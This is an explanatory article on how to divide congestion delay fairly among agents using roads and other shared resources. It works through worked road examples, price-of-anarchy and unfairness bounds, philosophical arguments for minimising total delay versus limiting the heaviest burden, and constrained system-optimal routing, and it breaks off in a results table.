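# Sharing delay fairly among agents that compete for congested resources

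## How congestion creates delay to be shared

Congestion is the slowing that agents cause one another when they use a limited resource at the same time. A road, a runway or a data link can carry only so much in an hour, and as demand nears that limit, some agents have to wait. An *agent* is whoever bears the waiting and has a claim to fair treatment, such as a driver, a flight, an airline, a data flow, a robot or a computer program. An agent's *delay* is the extra time it takes compared with having the resource to itself or, where there is a timetable, compared with its scheduled time. Economists, transport engineers and, more recently, computer scientists have studied for about a century how much delay a given amount of traffic must cause. How to divide that delay fairly is a separate question, but the two are connected because changing who waits often changes the total delay.

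The simplest case is a queue. Suppose five aircraft reach a runway together, and the runway can take one landing every two minutes. The first lands at once and the others wait two, four, six and eight minutes, for a total delay of 20 minutes. The landing order determines how long each flight waits, but doesn't change the total. On roads, the total delay depends on which routes drivers take, because a car entering a busy road slows the cars around it, and its driver could often have gone another way.

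### Latency functions and congestion games

A *latency function* gives the time needed to use a resource as a function of how many agents use it. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) assumes only that this function is smooth, is never negative, and never decreases as traffic grows. Road planners often use a more specific curve, the Bureau of Public Roads function, which multiplies the empty-road time by 1 + 0.15(x/c)⁴, where x is the number of vehicles trying to use the road and c is its capacity. Compared with a trip on an empty road, a trip takes 15% longer when demand equals capacity and 3.4 times as long when demand is twice capacity.

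In the graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) give an example in which 7,000 travellers choose between two roads in one hour. One road takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 vehicles; the other takes 10 minutes and has a capacity of 2,200. If everyone seeks the quicker road, 3,376 take the first and 3,624 take the second, and the trip takes 21 minutes on both. Congestion accounts for 11 of those minutes on the shorter road. They acknowledge that the curves relating travel time to traffic are approximations. Sensor readings from congested roads vary considerably, partly because of stop-and-go waves, and the basic model treats an entire rush hour as one steady state.

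In game theory, a *congestion game* has a set of resources, each with its own latency function, and a set of agents, each with a list of the combinations of resources that would serve its purpose, such as the routes from home to work. Each agent picks one combination, and its total delay is the sum of the latencies on the resources in it.

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that each has at least one stable outcome, in which no agent gains by switching alone. His proof uses a tally that adds up each resource's latency with one user, with two users, and so on up to the present number, and then sums the results across all resources. When one agent switches, the tally changes by exactly as much as that agent's own delay. Every switch that reduces an agent's delay therefore lowers the tally, and since there are only finitely many arrangements, the switching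 has to stop. But the tally is not the total time that everyone spends, so the switching may stop at an outcome where that total is higher than it needs to be.

### Two roads and a hundred drivers

Suppose 100 drivers want to make the same trip at the same hour. A short road takes 0.6 minutes times the number of cars on it. A long road takes 108 minutes, however many cars use it.

Economists have used pairs of roads like this since Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). According to McDonald's *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013), Pigou meant the example to illustrate a general claim about industries with diminishing returns, and dropped it from later editions. Frank Knight had meanwhile worked out the model in detail, with one road broad but badly surfaced and the other good but narrow. Transport economists began using it to model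 traffic in the 1950s.

Suppose first that the drivers choose for themselves. Even when the other 99 take the short road, the hundredth driver needs 60 minutes there and 108 on the long road, so everyone takes the short road. This is the *user equilibrium*, the outcome in which no agent can save time by changing its own choice. It is also called Nash equilibrium, from game theory, or Wardrop equilibrium. In a user equilibrium, all the routes in use between the same two points take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. Here each driver spends 60 minutes, for a total of 6,000 minutes.

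The prediction assumes that drivers want the quickest route and know how long each one takes. Boyles and colleagues think this is reasonable for commuters but poor for tourists. Real drivers may also not bother to switch routes to save a minute or two, but the gap here is 48 minutes, so that reluctance would not change the prediction. The agents don't have to be people. Roughgarden and Tardos, crediting a colleague, mention that the same equilibrium arises when a network protocol computes the shortest path for each user's data, provided it measures distance by latency.

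Now suppose instead that a central allocator decides which road each driver takes, much as air traffic managers assign landing slots. An allocator who cared only about the sum would look for the *system optimum*, the allocation with the smallest total travel time or delay, regardless of who bears it. With x drivers on the short road, the total is 0.6x² + 108(100 − x) minutes.

| Drivers on the short road | Minutes each | Drivers on the long road | Minutes each | Total minutes |
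|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | – | 6,000 |
| 95 | 57 | 5 | 108 | 5,955 |
| 90 | 54 | 10 | 108 | 5,940 |
| 80 | 48 | 20 | 108 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 | 108 | 6,900 |

The total is smallest with 90 drivers on the short road and 10 on the long one. Sending 20 the long way would bring it back up to 6,000, exactly where it stood when nobody went that way. (A driver alone on the short road would need 0.6 minutes, so delay is travel time less 0.6 for everyone, and totals of delay rank the allocations in the same order.)

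Drivers who choose for themselves overuse the short road because they don't bear the delay they add to other drivers' trips. Suppose 99 cars are already on the short road. A hundredth driver who joins them saves 48 minutes but adds 0.6 minutes to each of the other 99 trips, or 59.4 minutes in all, so the group as a whole loses 11.4 minutes. Economists call this kind of harm to people who had no say in the decision an *externality*.

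Boyles and colleagues write the total travel time that one more car adds as ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x), where ℓ is the latency function and ℓ′ is its slope. The first term is the car's own travel time, and the second is the extra time it adds for the x cars already there. For the short road, this *marginal cost* is 0.6x + 0.6x, or 1.2x, which reaches the long road's 108 minutes when x is 90. In a system optimum, every route in use between the same two points has the same marginal cost, whereas in a user equilibrium every such route has the same travel time, because drivers respond to the time they experience themselves.

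The optimum requires the allocator, or some other way of holding drivers to it, because any one of the ten could switch to the short road and arrive in 54.6 minutes instead of 108.

### The price of anarchy and Pareto improvements

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, measured how much a group loses when nobody is in charge by taking the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the social optimum. They were thinking of the internet, where users and service providers act for themselves and no authority enforces a minimum of total delay. Papadimitriou later named the ratio the *price of anarchy*. For the two roads, it is 6,000 divided by 5,940, or about 1.01.

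Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the optimal total never exceeds 4/3 when latency functions are straight lines and each agent is a negligible part of the traffic, whatever the shape of the network. With a finite number of agents, each large enough to slow the others noticeably, the limit is 5/2. The ratio has no limit if latency functions can be arbitrarily steep, but Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that the total time at equilibrium is never more than an optimal routing would need for twice as much traffic.

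The example reaches the 4/3 ratio if the long road takes 60 minutes instead of 108. All 100 drivers can still end up on the short road, since none would gain by leaving it, and the total is still 6,000 minutes. At the optimum, 50 drivers now take each road. Those on the short road need 30 minutes and those on the long road need 60, so the total is 4,500. No driver is worse off, because those on the long road spend the same 60 minutes as before. A change that makes at least one agent better off and no agent worse off is a *Pareto improvement*, and it is hard to see what objection a driver could have to one, except that others gained more.

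Building more road does not reliably produce such improvements. In one textbook case that Boyles and colleagues use, 30 vehicles choose between a road that always takes 50 minutes and a congestible one that takes 45 minutes plus one minute for each vehicle using it. Five vehicles take the congestible road, and every trip takes 50 minutes. When engineers improve that road so that it takes 40 minutes plus half a minute per vehicle, drivers switch to it until 20 are using it, and every trip still takes 50 minutes.

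In an example that Dietrich Braess devised, a new road makes every driver's trip longer. Six vehicles divide evenly between two routes and need 83 minutes each. A new link then joins the two routes and opens a third path, which looks quicker at first. Drivers switch to it one after another until all three paths take 92 minutes. An allocator who closed the link would save every driver nine minutes, which is a Pareto improvement.

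With the long road back at 108 minutes, no allocation is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, because any other allocation puts at least one driver on the long road, and that driver loses 48 minutes. Moving from the optimum back to the equilibrium isn't a Pareto improvement either, because ninety drivers lose six minutes each. Choosing between the two therefore means weighing one person's minutes against another's.

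### Should the ten be sent?

Ninety drivers would save 6 minutes each, or 540 minutes in all. The other ten would lose 48 minutes each, or 480 in all, and would spend twice as long on the road as the rest. Total travel time would fall by 1%, from 6,000 minutes to 5,940. This calculation shows how many drivers should take the longer trip but not which ones, because each of the more than 17 trillion ways to pick ten drivers out of a hundred gives the same total.

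This problem also arises beyond small examples. In *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) warn that central routing can discriminate against some users by giving them disproportionately slow routes. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) describes optimal traffic patterns as often unfair for the same reason.

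People give five main answers in such cases. Those who want the least total delay would send ten drivers the long way. Those whose first concern is the heaviest individual burden would keep them on the short road, where nobody needs more than 60 minutes. Others would weigh the gains against the losses, but give a minute more weight when it falls on somebody who already has a long delay. A fourth group would assign delay by the order in which the agents were already due to use the resource, an approach familiar from airports. Others would send ten drivers the long way provided that the burden rotates from day to day, or that the ninety who gain compensate the ten who lose.

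## The case for minimising total delay

People who would send ten drivers down the long road usually argue from equality. They hold that a minute on the road counts the same whoever loses it, so treating a hundred drivers equally means counting every minute once and choosing the allocation with the fewest total minutes. On this view, refusing to send the ten gives their minutes more weight than those of the other ninety.

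### Counting everyone's time equally

The economist John Harsanyi made an argument for this view that applies closely to the two roads. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he asks how a person would choose between two arrangements without knowing which place they would occupy in either. In a group of n people, the chooser has a 1/n chance of taking each place. A rational chooser would pick the arrangement with the higher average utility, where utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it.

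A driver who reasons this way expects a 60-minute trip if everyone takes the short road. If the allocator sends ten drivers the long way, the driver has a 90% chance of a 54-minute trip and a 10% chance of a 108-minute one, which averages 59.4 minutes. The driver would therefore vote to send the ten, although this shortens the expected trip by only 36 seconds.

Harsanyi argues against the principle that the worst-off person's interests come first by imagining a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under this principle, the doctor would treat the cancer patient, but a utilitarian would treat the otherwise healthy patient, who would benefit much more. The example gives little support for sending the ten drivers. The healthy patient has more at stake than the cancer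 patient, but each of the ten drivers has more at stake than any of the ninety people who gain. The ten lose because the ninety small gains add up to more. Whether small gains to many people can outweigh large losses to a few is a separate moral dispute.

The theory also adds up utilities, not minutes. The two sums rank the allocations alike if losing 48 minutes is eight times as bad as saving six minutes is good. But a driver who arrives 48 minutes later may miss a shift or a flight, and many drivers would barely notice six minutes. The ninety gain 540 minutes and the ten lose 480, so if a lost minute matters more than 1.125 times as much as a saved one, a consistent utilitarian leaves everyone on the short road. Harsanyi would infer the right weight from the risks that people accept. If drivers turned down a 90% chance of saving six minutes because it came with a 10% chance of losing 48,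 that would show that long delays are worse for them than a count of minutes implies. Minimising total minutes only approximates the utilitarian aim, but it is a sensible default for an allocator who does not know how drivers weigh long delays against small savings.

Other economists have tried to avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks (1939) objected in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that adding up different people's satisfactions requires weights, and that equal weights are only one possible choice. Following Nicholas Kaldor, he asked instead whether the people who gain from a change could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. If they can, the change makes the system more efficient at satisfying wants.

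Sending the ten passes this test if every driver puts the same money value on a minute. Each of the ninety could pay the value of 5 minutes and 20 seconds, which would cover the ten drivers' 480 minutes and still leave each of the ninety 40 seconds better off. The change would fail if the ten valued a minute at over 12.5% more than the ninety did. An allocator who knew what each driver would pay could increase the surplus by sending the ten who minded least, and so would have a reason to choose those ten that the sum of minutes doesn't provide.

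The test requires only that compensation be possible. Hicks did not think that losers should always receive it, but he observed that reforms without it had left behind "a roll of victims". He advised economists to judge each reform together with a workable way of compensating the losers, and expected that many reforms with small gains would then fail. Sending the ten could easily fail for this reason. The payments would transfer the value of 480 minutes for a surplus of 60, so the surplus would be gone if running the scheme cost an eighth of the money transferred.

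### Finding the optimum

At the system optimum, all routes in use between the same two points have the same marginal cost. If one had a higher marginal cost than another, moving a little traffic to the other would reduce the total delay. For the same reason, no unused route has a lower marginal cost. The reverse, that any allocation with this property is an optimum, requires the total time spent on each road to be a convex function of traffic, meaning that each extra car adds at least as much to the total as the one before it.

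On the two roads, the 90th driver to take the short road needs 54 minutes and adds a total of 53.4 minutes to the other drivers' trips. The sum, 107.4 minutes, is just under the 108 minutes of the long road. For a 91st driver the sum would be 108.6 minutes, so that driver should take the long road.

Roughgarden and Tardos present an equivalent result from the 1950s. If each road's latency function is replaced by its marginal cost, drivers who choose selfishly settle at the optimum of the original problem. With 90 cars on the short road, each driver there spends 54 minutes and adds about 54 minutes to other people's trips. A driver who had to count both would face a total of 108 minutes, the same as on the long road, and would have no reason to switch. Tolls can charge drivers for the delay they add to others.

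The result also makes the optimum practical to compute, because a method that finds equilibria will find optima when given the marginal costs. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2007), in *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks*, note that computers can find both to any desired accuracy in a reasonable time, but that minimising the longest trip is much harder.

### How much time an optimum can save

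When latency functions are straight lines, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, so optimisation can save at most a quarter of total travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos prove the 4/3 limit by adding the traffic in two halves.

Suppose a road takes ax + b minutes when it carries x cars, where a and b are fixed and not negative. Its marginal cost is then 2ax + b. If half the cars on every road are removed from the equilibrium, a road that carried x cars now carries x/2, and its marginal cost is 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b, which is the time it took at equilibrium. All the routes in use between two points took equally long then, so they have equal marginal costs now, and the halved traffic is at an optimum. Its total time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, because there are half as many cars and each takes at least half as long as before.

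Suppose the other half of the traffic now returns in whatever way adds least to the total travel time. Because the total is convex, each returning car adds at least the marginal cost that applied before any of them returned, which equals the equilibrium travel time. The returning half therefore adds at least half of the equilibrium total. Together with the quarter from the first half, this means that any routing of the full traffic takes at least three quarters of the equilibrium total.

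If the long road takes 60 minutes, drivers spend 6,000 minutes in total at equilibrium. When they split evenly, the 50 on the short road spend 1,500 minutes in all, exactly a quarter of that total, and the 50 on the long road spend 3,000, exactly half.

Steeper latency functions allow larger savings. Correa and colleagues give limits of 1.626 for polynomials of degree two and 1.896 for degree three. For degree four, the shape of the Bureau of Public Roads function, the limit is about 2.15. Suppose the long road takes 60 minutes and the short road takes 60(x/100)⁴. At equilibrium, everyone again takes the short road, and each trip lasts 60 minutes. At the optimum, 67 drivers take the short road, in 12 minutes each, and 33 take the long one. The total falls from 6,000 minutes to about 2,790, and nobody's trip gets longer.

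In some networks, the optimum saves no time over the equilibrium. If every road's travel time is strictly proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, then each road's marginal cost is exactly twice its travel time. Equalising travel times therefore equalises marginal costs too, so the equilibrium is optimal. An optimum can save time only when congestion makes up a larger share of the trip on some routes than on others, and this difference also makes the optimal travel times unequal.

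### How unequal an optimum can be

Correa and colleagues measure inequality by the *unfairness ratio*, the longest time divided by the shortest among agents with the same origin and destination. This ratio is 1 at any user equilibrium. It is 108/54, or 2, at the optimum for the two roads.

A driver on the long road might care less about how the ninety on the short road fare than about how long the trip would have taken without the allocator. Roughgarden, in *How Unfair is Optimal Routing*, therefore divides the longest time at the optimum by the time at equilibrium, which here gives 108/60, or 1.8. His extreme case is a pair of roads in which the optimum sends a very small fraction of the traffic onto a road that takes nearly twice the equilibrium time. He calls these drivers "martyrs". In the two-road example, the optimum sends only one driver onto the long road if that road takes 118.8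 minutes. That driver loses 58.8 minutes and the other 99 save 0.6 minutes each, for a net gain of 36 seconds across the whole group.

Calling the driver a martyr suggests that the allocator is using one person to benefit the rest. Harsanyi rejects a similar charge against utilitarianism. In his view, we use people as mere means when we use their bodies or abilities, and perhaps their property, without proper concern for their interests. He does not think we do so when we deny them something they had no prior right to and give it to others who would gain more from it. This is a fair reply for a public road that no driver owns. It is weaker when agents already have some claim to the resource, as an airline might if it has sold tickets for a scheduled landing time.

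Roughgarden's example is close to the worst that can happen with straight-line latency functions. The limit depends on *steepness*, the largest possible ratio of a road's marginal cost to its travel time. For a road that takes ax + b minutes, this ratio is (2ax + b)/(ax + b), which is never more than 2. For polynomials of degree n with no negative coefficients, it is at most n + 1.

Let γ be the greatest steepness of any road in the network, and let M be the marginal cost shared by all the routes in use between two points at the optimum. A car's marginal cost includes its own travel time, so none of these routes takes longer than M. The marginal cost is also at most γ times the travel time, so none of them takes less than M/γ. The longest time is therefore at most γ times the shortest, which bounds the unfairness ratio. For the two roads, M is 108 and γ is 2, so every trip must take between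 54 and 108 minutes, and the roads take exactly 54 and 108 minutes.

The same limit applies to the comparison with equilibrium when all agents share one origin and one destination. Let L be the time that everyone takes at equilibrium. The optimum minimises total time, so its mean time can't exceed L, and at least one route it uses takes L or less. Every route it uses takes at least M/γ, so M is at most γL. Nobody at the optimum takes longer than M, so nobody takes more than γ times as long as at equilibrium.

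With straight-line latency functions, then, a driver's travel time at an optimum is at most twice the time it is compared with, whichever comparison the driver makes. With the fourth-power curves of road planning the limit is 5, and the fourth-power example above comes very close to it, with some drivers taking 60 minutes and others 12. Su and colleagues prove that if the network may include roads with constant travel times, γ is the lowest possible limit for both measures, and also for average unfairness, which compares the mean time with the shortest. They also prove that with one origin and destination, the unfairness ratio at an optimum is always larger than the ratio to equilibrium, unless both are 1. The fastest drivers at the optimum are at least as fast as they would be at equilibrium, so comparing other drivers with them is more demanding.

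Correa and colleagues collect these limits for networks with one origin, one destination and straight-line latency functions. The table below compares their limits with the values for the two roads. It gives the longest time and the mean time each as a multiple of the smallest value that any allocation could achieve.

| Allocation | Longest time | Mean time | Unfairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System optimum: limit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
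| – long road takes 60 minutes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| – long road takes 108 minutes | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |
| User equilibrium: limit | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| – long road takes 60 minutes | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| – long road takes 108 minutes | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |

At equilibrium everyone's trip takes equally long, so the longest time equals the mean. That mean is at most 4/3 of the optimal mean, which can't be greater than the longest time under any allocation. The equilibrium's longest time is therefore at most 4/3 of the longest time under any other allocation.

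Letting drivers choose their own routes can also produce extreme burdens. On these figures, the equilibrium looks safer for the worst-off because it can't lengthen the longest trip by more than a third, but that guarantee depends on everyone having the same origin and destination. Correa and colleagues construct a chain of n origins that feed one destination, in which the longest trip takes n units of time at equilibrium, although coordinated routing could bring every trip close to one unit.

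When trips have several stages, an allocator can often reduce inequality without adding to the total. Suppose drivers pass through two pairs of roads in succession, each like the pair whose long road takes 60 minutes. Su and colleagues use this arrangement to show that road counts alone do not determine the unfairness ratio. The optimum puts 50 drivers on each road at each stage. If the same 50 get the short road both times, they need 60 minutes and the others need 120. If the drivers swap roads between stages, everyone needs 90. The total is 9,000 minutes either way.

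A two-stage example from Correa and colleagues, with curved latency functions, shows how much can depend on who gets the slow road. Everyone takes 2 units of time at equilibrium, and the mean at the optimum is 1.37. If the allocator gives some drivers the slow road at both stages, those drivers take 2.29 units, longer than at equilibrium. If nobody gets the slow road twice, the longest trip takes 1.62 units, so everyone does better than at equilibrium. Total delay is the same either way, so an allocator who looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer one assignment to the other.

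### Two optima with the same unfairness ratio

At the optimum for the two roads, drivers on the short road take half as long as those on the long road, so the unfairness ratio is 2. This holds for any long-road travel time from 60 to 108 minutes, but the time the group saves and the time the diverted drivers lose vary with it.

| Minutes on the long road | Drivers sent that way | Minutes each of them loses compared with equilibrium | Total minutes saved | Share of equilibrium total saved | Break-even weight of a lost minute |
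|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 1,500 | 25% | none |
| 72 | 40 | 12 | 960 | 16% | 3 |
| 84 | 30 | 24 | 540 | 9% | 1.75 |
| 96 | 20 | 36 | 240 | 4% | 1.33 |
| 108 | 10 | 48 | 60 | 1% | 1.125 |

The last column shows how many saved minutes one lost minute would have to outweigh for the optimum to be no better than the equilibrium.

When the long road takes 60 minutes, the optimum saves fifty drivers half an hour each and the other fifty lose nothing, so the case for it doesn't depend on adding up different people's minutes. Harsanyi's imagined chooser would accept the change, and so would someone who cared only about the longest trip, which takes 60 minutes either way. Drivers on the long road can still complain that others get there in half the time. But an allocator who insisted on an unfairness ratio of 1 would give up the entire saving of 1,500 minutes, and the drivers who complained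 would arrive no sooner.

When the long road takes 108 minutes, the case for the optimum depends on how much one person's minutes count relative to another's. A utilitarian who thinks that long delays are somewhat worse per minute than short ones could reasonably oppose the optimum, and a follower of Hicks could oppose it because compensating the ten diverted drivers might cost more than the surplus. The utilitarian case is much stronger in the middle of the table, where the long road takes 84 minutes. There the group saves 9% of its travel time, and a lost minute would have to matter 1.75 times as much as a saved one to cancel the gain. A principle that rejected every optimum with an unfairness ratio of 2 would reject both cases, even though the total saving in the 84-minute case is nine times as large and each diverted driver loses half as much.

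## The case for limiting the heaviest burden

A commuter who loses 48 minutes on one day in ten and saves six on each of the other nine is six minutes ahead after ten days, and has little reason to complain. Sending ten drivers out of a hundred down the long road has the same arithmetic, but the losses and savings fall on different people. Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it takes the rule by which one person sensibly weighs losses against gains and applies it to a whole society as if its members were a single person.

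Rawls would allow only those inequalities that are in each person's interests. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying the test to a pair of roads stretches it. When the long road takes 108 minutes, the ten diverted drivers do worse than they would under equal treatment, so they have a self-interested reason to prefer equality. When it takes 60 minutes, nobody has such a reason, although the unfairness ratio is the same.

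Economists call the rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible *maximin*. Harsanyi ridicules it with the example of a New Yorker who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so anyone who considers only the worst possible outcome must turn it down. A year before Harsanyi's article appeared, Rawls (1974) had written in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that a criterion for dividing advantages among people and a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the criterion do not rely on the rule. Harsanyi's example therefore does not count against the criterion, because it involves only one person, who takes a risk for their own benefit.

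### One complaint at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion by comparing individual complaints. In his best-known case, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and Jones's injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

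Munoz-Dardé (2019), in *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity*, explains this verdict by the rule that people may reject a principle only by appealing to concerns that bear directly on individuals. Each viewer can complain of missing fifteen minutes of football, but no individual suffers the sum of those losses, so nobody can complain of the sum. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and doubts that most people would share Scanlon's conviction. This doubt is serious because the case gets its force from readers' agreement, and a long drive is a much weaker complaint than electric shocks.

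Suppose the strength of a driver's complaint is the number of minutes that driver would save under the other allocation. On the two roads, each of the ten diverted drivers has a complaint of 48 minutes against the optimum, and each of the other ninety has a complaint of only six against the equilibrium. An allocator that minimises the strongest complaint should therefore leave everyone on the short road. However, comparing complaints does not always favour the worst-off. If the long road took 72 minutes, the optimum would lengthen forty drivers' trips by 12 minutes each and shorten the other sixty drivers' trips by 24. The strongest complaint would then be against the equilibrium, even though the optimum raises the longest trip from 60 minutes to 72. The two sides' complaints are equal when the long road takes about 80 minutes, because the diverted drivers then lose 20 minutes and the others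 save 20.

### Whether small losses add up

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, uses a chain of comparisons to defend adding up small losses. It would be absurd to hold that one mildly sprained ankle is worse than any number of mild headaches, so enough headaches must be worse than a sprain. In the same way, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up through mutilation to death. If "better than" is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), then enough headaches are worse than one death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either give up transitivity or find a misfortune that no number of slightly lesser ones could outweigh.

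The chain is more persuasive for delay than for death, because long and short delays differ only in length. Suppose it is worse for three drivers to lose 24 minutes each than for one to lose 48, worse for nine to lose 12 than for three to lose 24, and worse for 27 to lose six than for nine to lose 12. Then it is worse for 27 drivers to lose six minutes each than for one to lose 48, and an allocator who refuses to add up small delays has to say which step is wrong. But the optimum saves only nine drivers six minutes each for every driver who loses 48. Someone could accept every step and still refuse to send the ten, so the argument rules out an absolute ban on such trades but doesn't show that this one is worth making.

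Norcross also argues from speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, yet most people don't think their government is obliged to impose one. They accept some deaths for the convenience of many. Norcross considers eight differences that might make this acceptable but trading a life for relief from headaches unacceptable, and rejects them all. Not knowing the victims in advance makes no moral difference, for instance, because a law to execute two voters picked at random tomorrow is no better than a law to execute two whom officials picked at random today. Supporters of higher limits also can't say that every victim shared in the benefit, since some are pedestrians and others die from the extra pollution.

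Norcross (1998) reaches the same conclusion in a later article, *Great harms from small benefits grow*, by considering small risks. If five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, about five will die, which is worse than one death. Yet most people would run such a risk to avoid a day-long headache. Five million headaches are therefore worse than the five million risks, and so worse than one death.

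Dorsey (2009) replies that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life, because the two differ in their importance to a person's well-being. If that is right, it protects an ambulance patient against any number of delayed commuters, but it doesn't protect a commuter who arrives 48 minutes late and suffers no other harm. The arguments of Rawls and Scanlon therefore support giving heavy burdens extra weight, and perhaps setting an absolute limit where delay turns into another kind of harm. They less clearly support a rule against lengthening anyone's trip for the sake of others.

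### Minimising the longest trip

To limit the heaviest burden, an allocator can minimise the longest travel time, then the next longest, and so on. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic* rule because it ranks allocations the way a dictionary orders words, considering the next longest time only when there is a tie. Network engineers call it max-min fairness.

If the long road takes 108 minutes, the rule keeps everyone on the short road, since diverting even one driver would raise the longest time from 60 minutes to 108. If the long road takes 60 minutes, the longest trip is 60 minutes under any allocation, so the choice depends on the tie-break. Sending one driver the long way leaves one trip of 60 minutes and 99 of 59.4, which saves 59.4 minutes in total. Sending a second would leave two trips of 60 minutes, so the lexicographic rule stops at one. An allocator who broke the tie by total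 time instead would send fifty drivers the long way and save 1,500 minutes without lengthening the longest trip. The lexicographic rule gives up nearly all of that saving because it doesn't allow adding 0.6 minutes to one driver's trip to take 0.6 minutes off each of 98 others.

Minimising the longest trip can make trips less equal. Correa and colleagues give a two-stage example with curved latency functions. At the system optimum, if nobody gets the slow road twice, the longest trip takes 1.62, the mean is 1.37 and the unfairness ratio is 1.70. Minimising the longest trip gives four fifths of the drivers a time of 1.6 and the rest 0.72. This shortens the longest trip by 0.02 but raises the mean to 1.42 and the unfairness ratio to 2.22. Correa and colleagues prove that when latency functions are straight lines and everyone has the same origin and destination, at least one of the allocations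 that minimise the longest trip gives everyone the same time.

Correa and colleagues prove that even then, finding such an allocation is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof turns a problem known to be hard, *Partition*, into a traffic problem. Partition is the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

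Each number q on the list becomes one stage of a journey, and each stage has two roads. One road always takes q minutes, and the other takes q multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Total time is smallest only when half the drivers take each road at every stage. Half of them then need q/2 minutes and half need q, so the mean is three quarters of q for the stage and three quarters of the list's sum for the journey. The longest trip can't be shorter than the mean, and it equals the mean only if everyone takes equally long. A driver's trip takes three quarters of the sum only when the numbers for the stages where that driver gets the faster road add up to half the sum. The longest trip can therefore be three quarters of the sum only if the list can be split into two parts with equal sums.

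With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, half the drivers can take the faster road on the stages of length 1 and 2, and the other half on the stage of length 3, so everyone needs 4.5 minutes. Three stages are easy to solve by hand, but the number of possible groupings doubles with each added stage. The proof also shows that the problem stays hard even if the right number of drivers for each road is known, because the allocator still has to decide who gets the faster road at each stage.

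### A cap on unequal routes

An allocator can cap inequality and minimise total time within that cap, which gives a *constrained system optimum*, instead of minimising the longest trip. On the two roads, if just one driver goes the long way, that trip takes 108 minutes and the others take 59.4, an unfairness ratio of about 1.82. Under any lower cap, everyone must take the short road. A cap of 1.9 allows five drivers to go the long way, for a total of 5,955 minutes, and a cap of 2 allows the full optimum of 5,940 minutes.

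In this example, tightening the cap from 2 to 1.9 reduces the number of drivers on the long road but doesn't shorten their trip. Five drivers move to the short road, and the five who remain on the long one still need 108 minutes. The ratio falls only because the short road slows from 54 minutes to 57.

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues introduced the constrained optimum in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (2002; journal article 2005). They had in mind in-car navigation, which can recommend a route but can't make anyone follow it, and few drivers would accept a much slower route for the good of the community. Capping the experienced ratio directly is difficult because travel times change whenever the allocator moves traffic. Jahn and colleagues therefore give each road a *normal length*, a number they fix before assigning any traffic. A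 route is acceptable if its normal length is at most a chosen multiple of the shortest one between the same two points. The allocator then minimises total travel time using only acceptable routes.

The normal length could be distance, travel time on empty roads, or travel time at equilibrium. A lone driver needs 0.6 minutes on the short road and 108 on the long one, so a cap based on empty-road times excludes the long road unless the multiple is at least 180. With equilibrium times, the lengths are 60 and 108, and a multiple of 1.8 is enough. If the two roads cover the same distance, a cap based on distance excludes neither. In each case, the cap determines only whether the long road can be used. Once it can, the allocator may send all ten drivers down it, and the experienced ratio is then 2 regardless of the multiple.

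Jahn and colleagues compared the options on the road network of Neukölln, a district of Berlin. With empty-road times, every multiple below 1.4 gave a higher total travel time than the equilibrium, because too few routes were acceptable and traffic crowded onto them. Equilibrium times rule this out because all the routes that drivers use at equilibrium are equally long and no other route is shorter. The equilibrium therefore always satisfies the cap, and the constrained optimum can't be worse. *Efficiency and fairness of system-optimal routing with user constraints* (2006) added a proof that, with normal lengths measured at equilibrium, the assignment is efficient and the travel times of different users do not differ too much.

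Jahn and colleagues compute the assignment by starting from an acceptable pattern of traffic and improving it in rounds. In each round they hold the marginal cost of every road fixed, find the acceptable route with the lowest marginal cost for each origin and destination, and shift traffic towards those routes by the amount that lowers the total most. The route search tracks both marginal cost and normal length, so at each junction it keeps every partial route that no other beats on both counts. This search is NP-hard, but it was manageable on real maps. With a multiple of 1.02, computing the assignment for all of Berlin, with 12,100 junctions and 49,689 pairs of origins and destinations, took about 21 minutes on a computer of the time.

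The table gives results for seven networks when no route may be more than 2% longer than the shortest, measured in equilibrium travel times. The last two columns show the ratio of a driver's travel time to that of the fastest driver on the same trip, at the level that 99% of drivers do not exceed.

| Network | Time the optimum saves over equilibrium | Share of that saving kept under the cap | Ratio for 99% of drivers, with cap | Ratio for 99% of drivers, at optimum |
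|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 3.3% | 77% | 1.26 | 1.30 |
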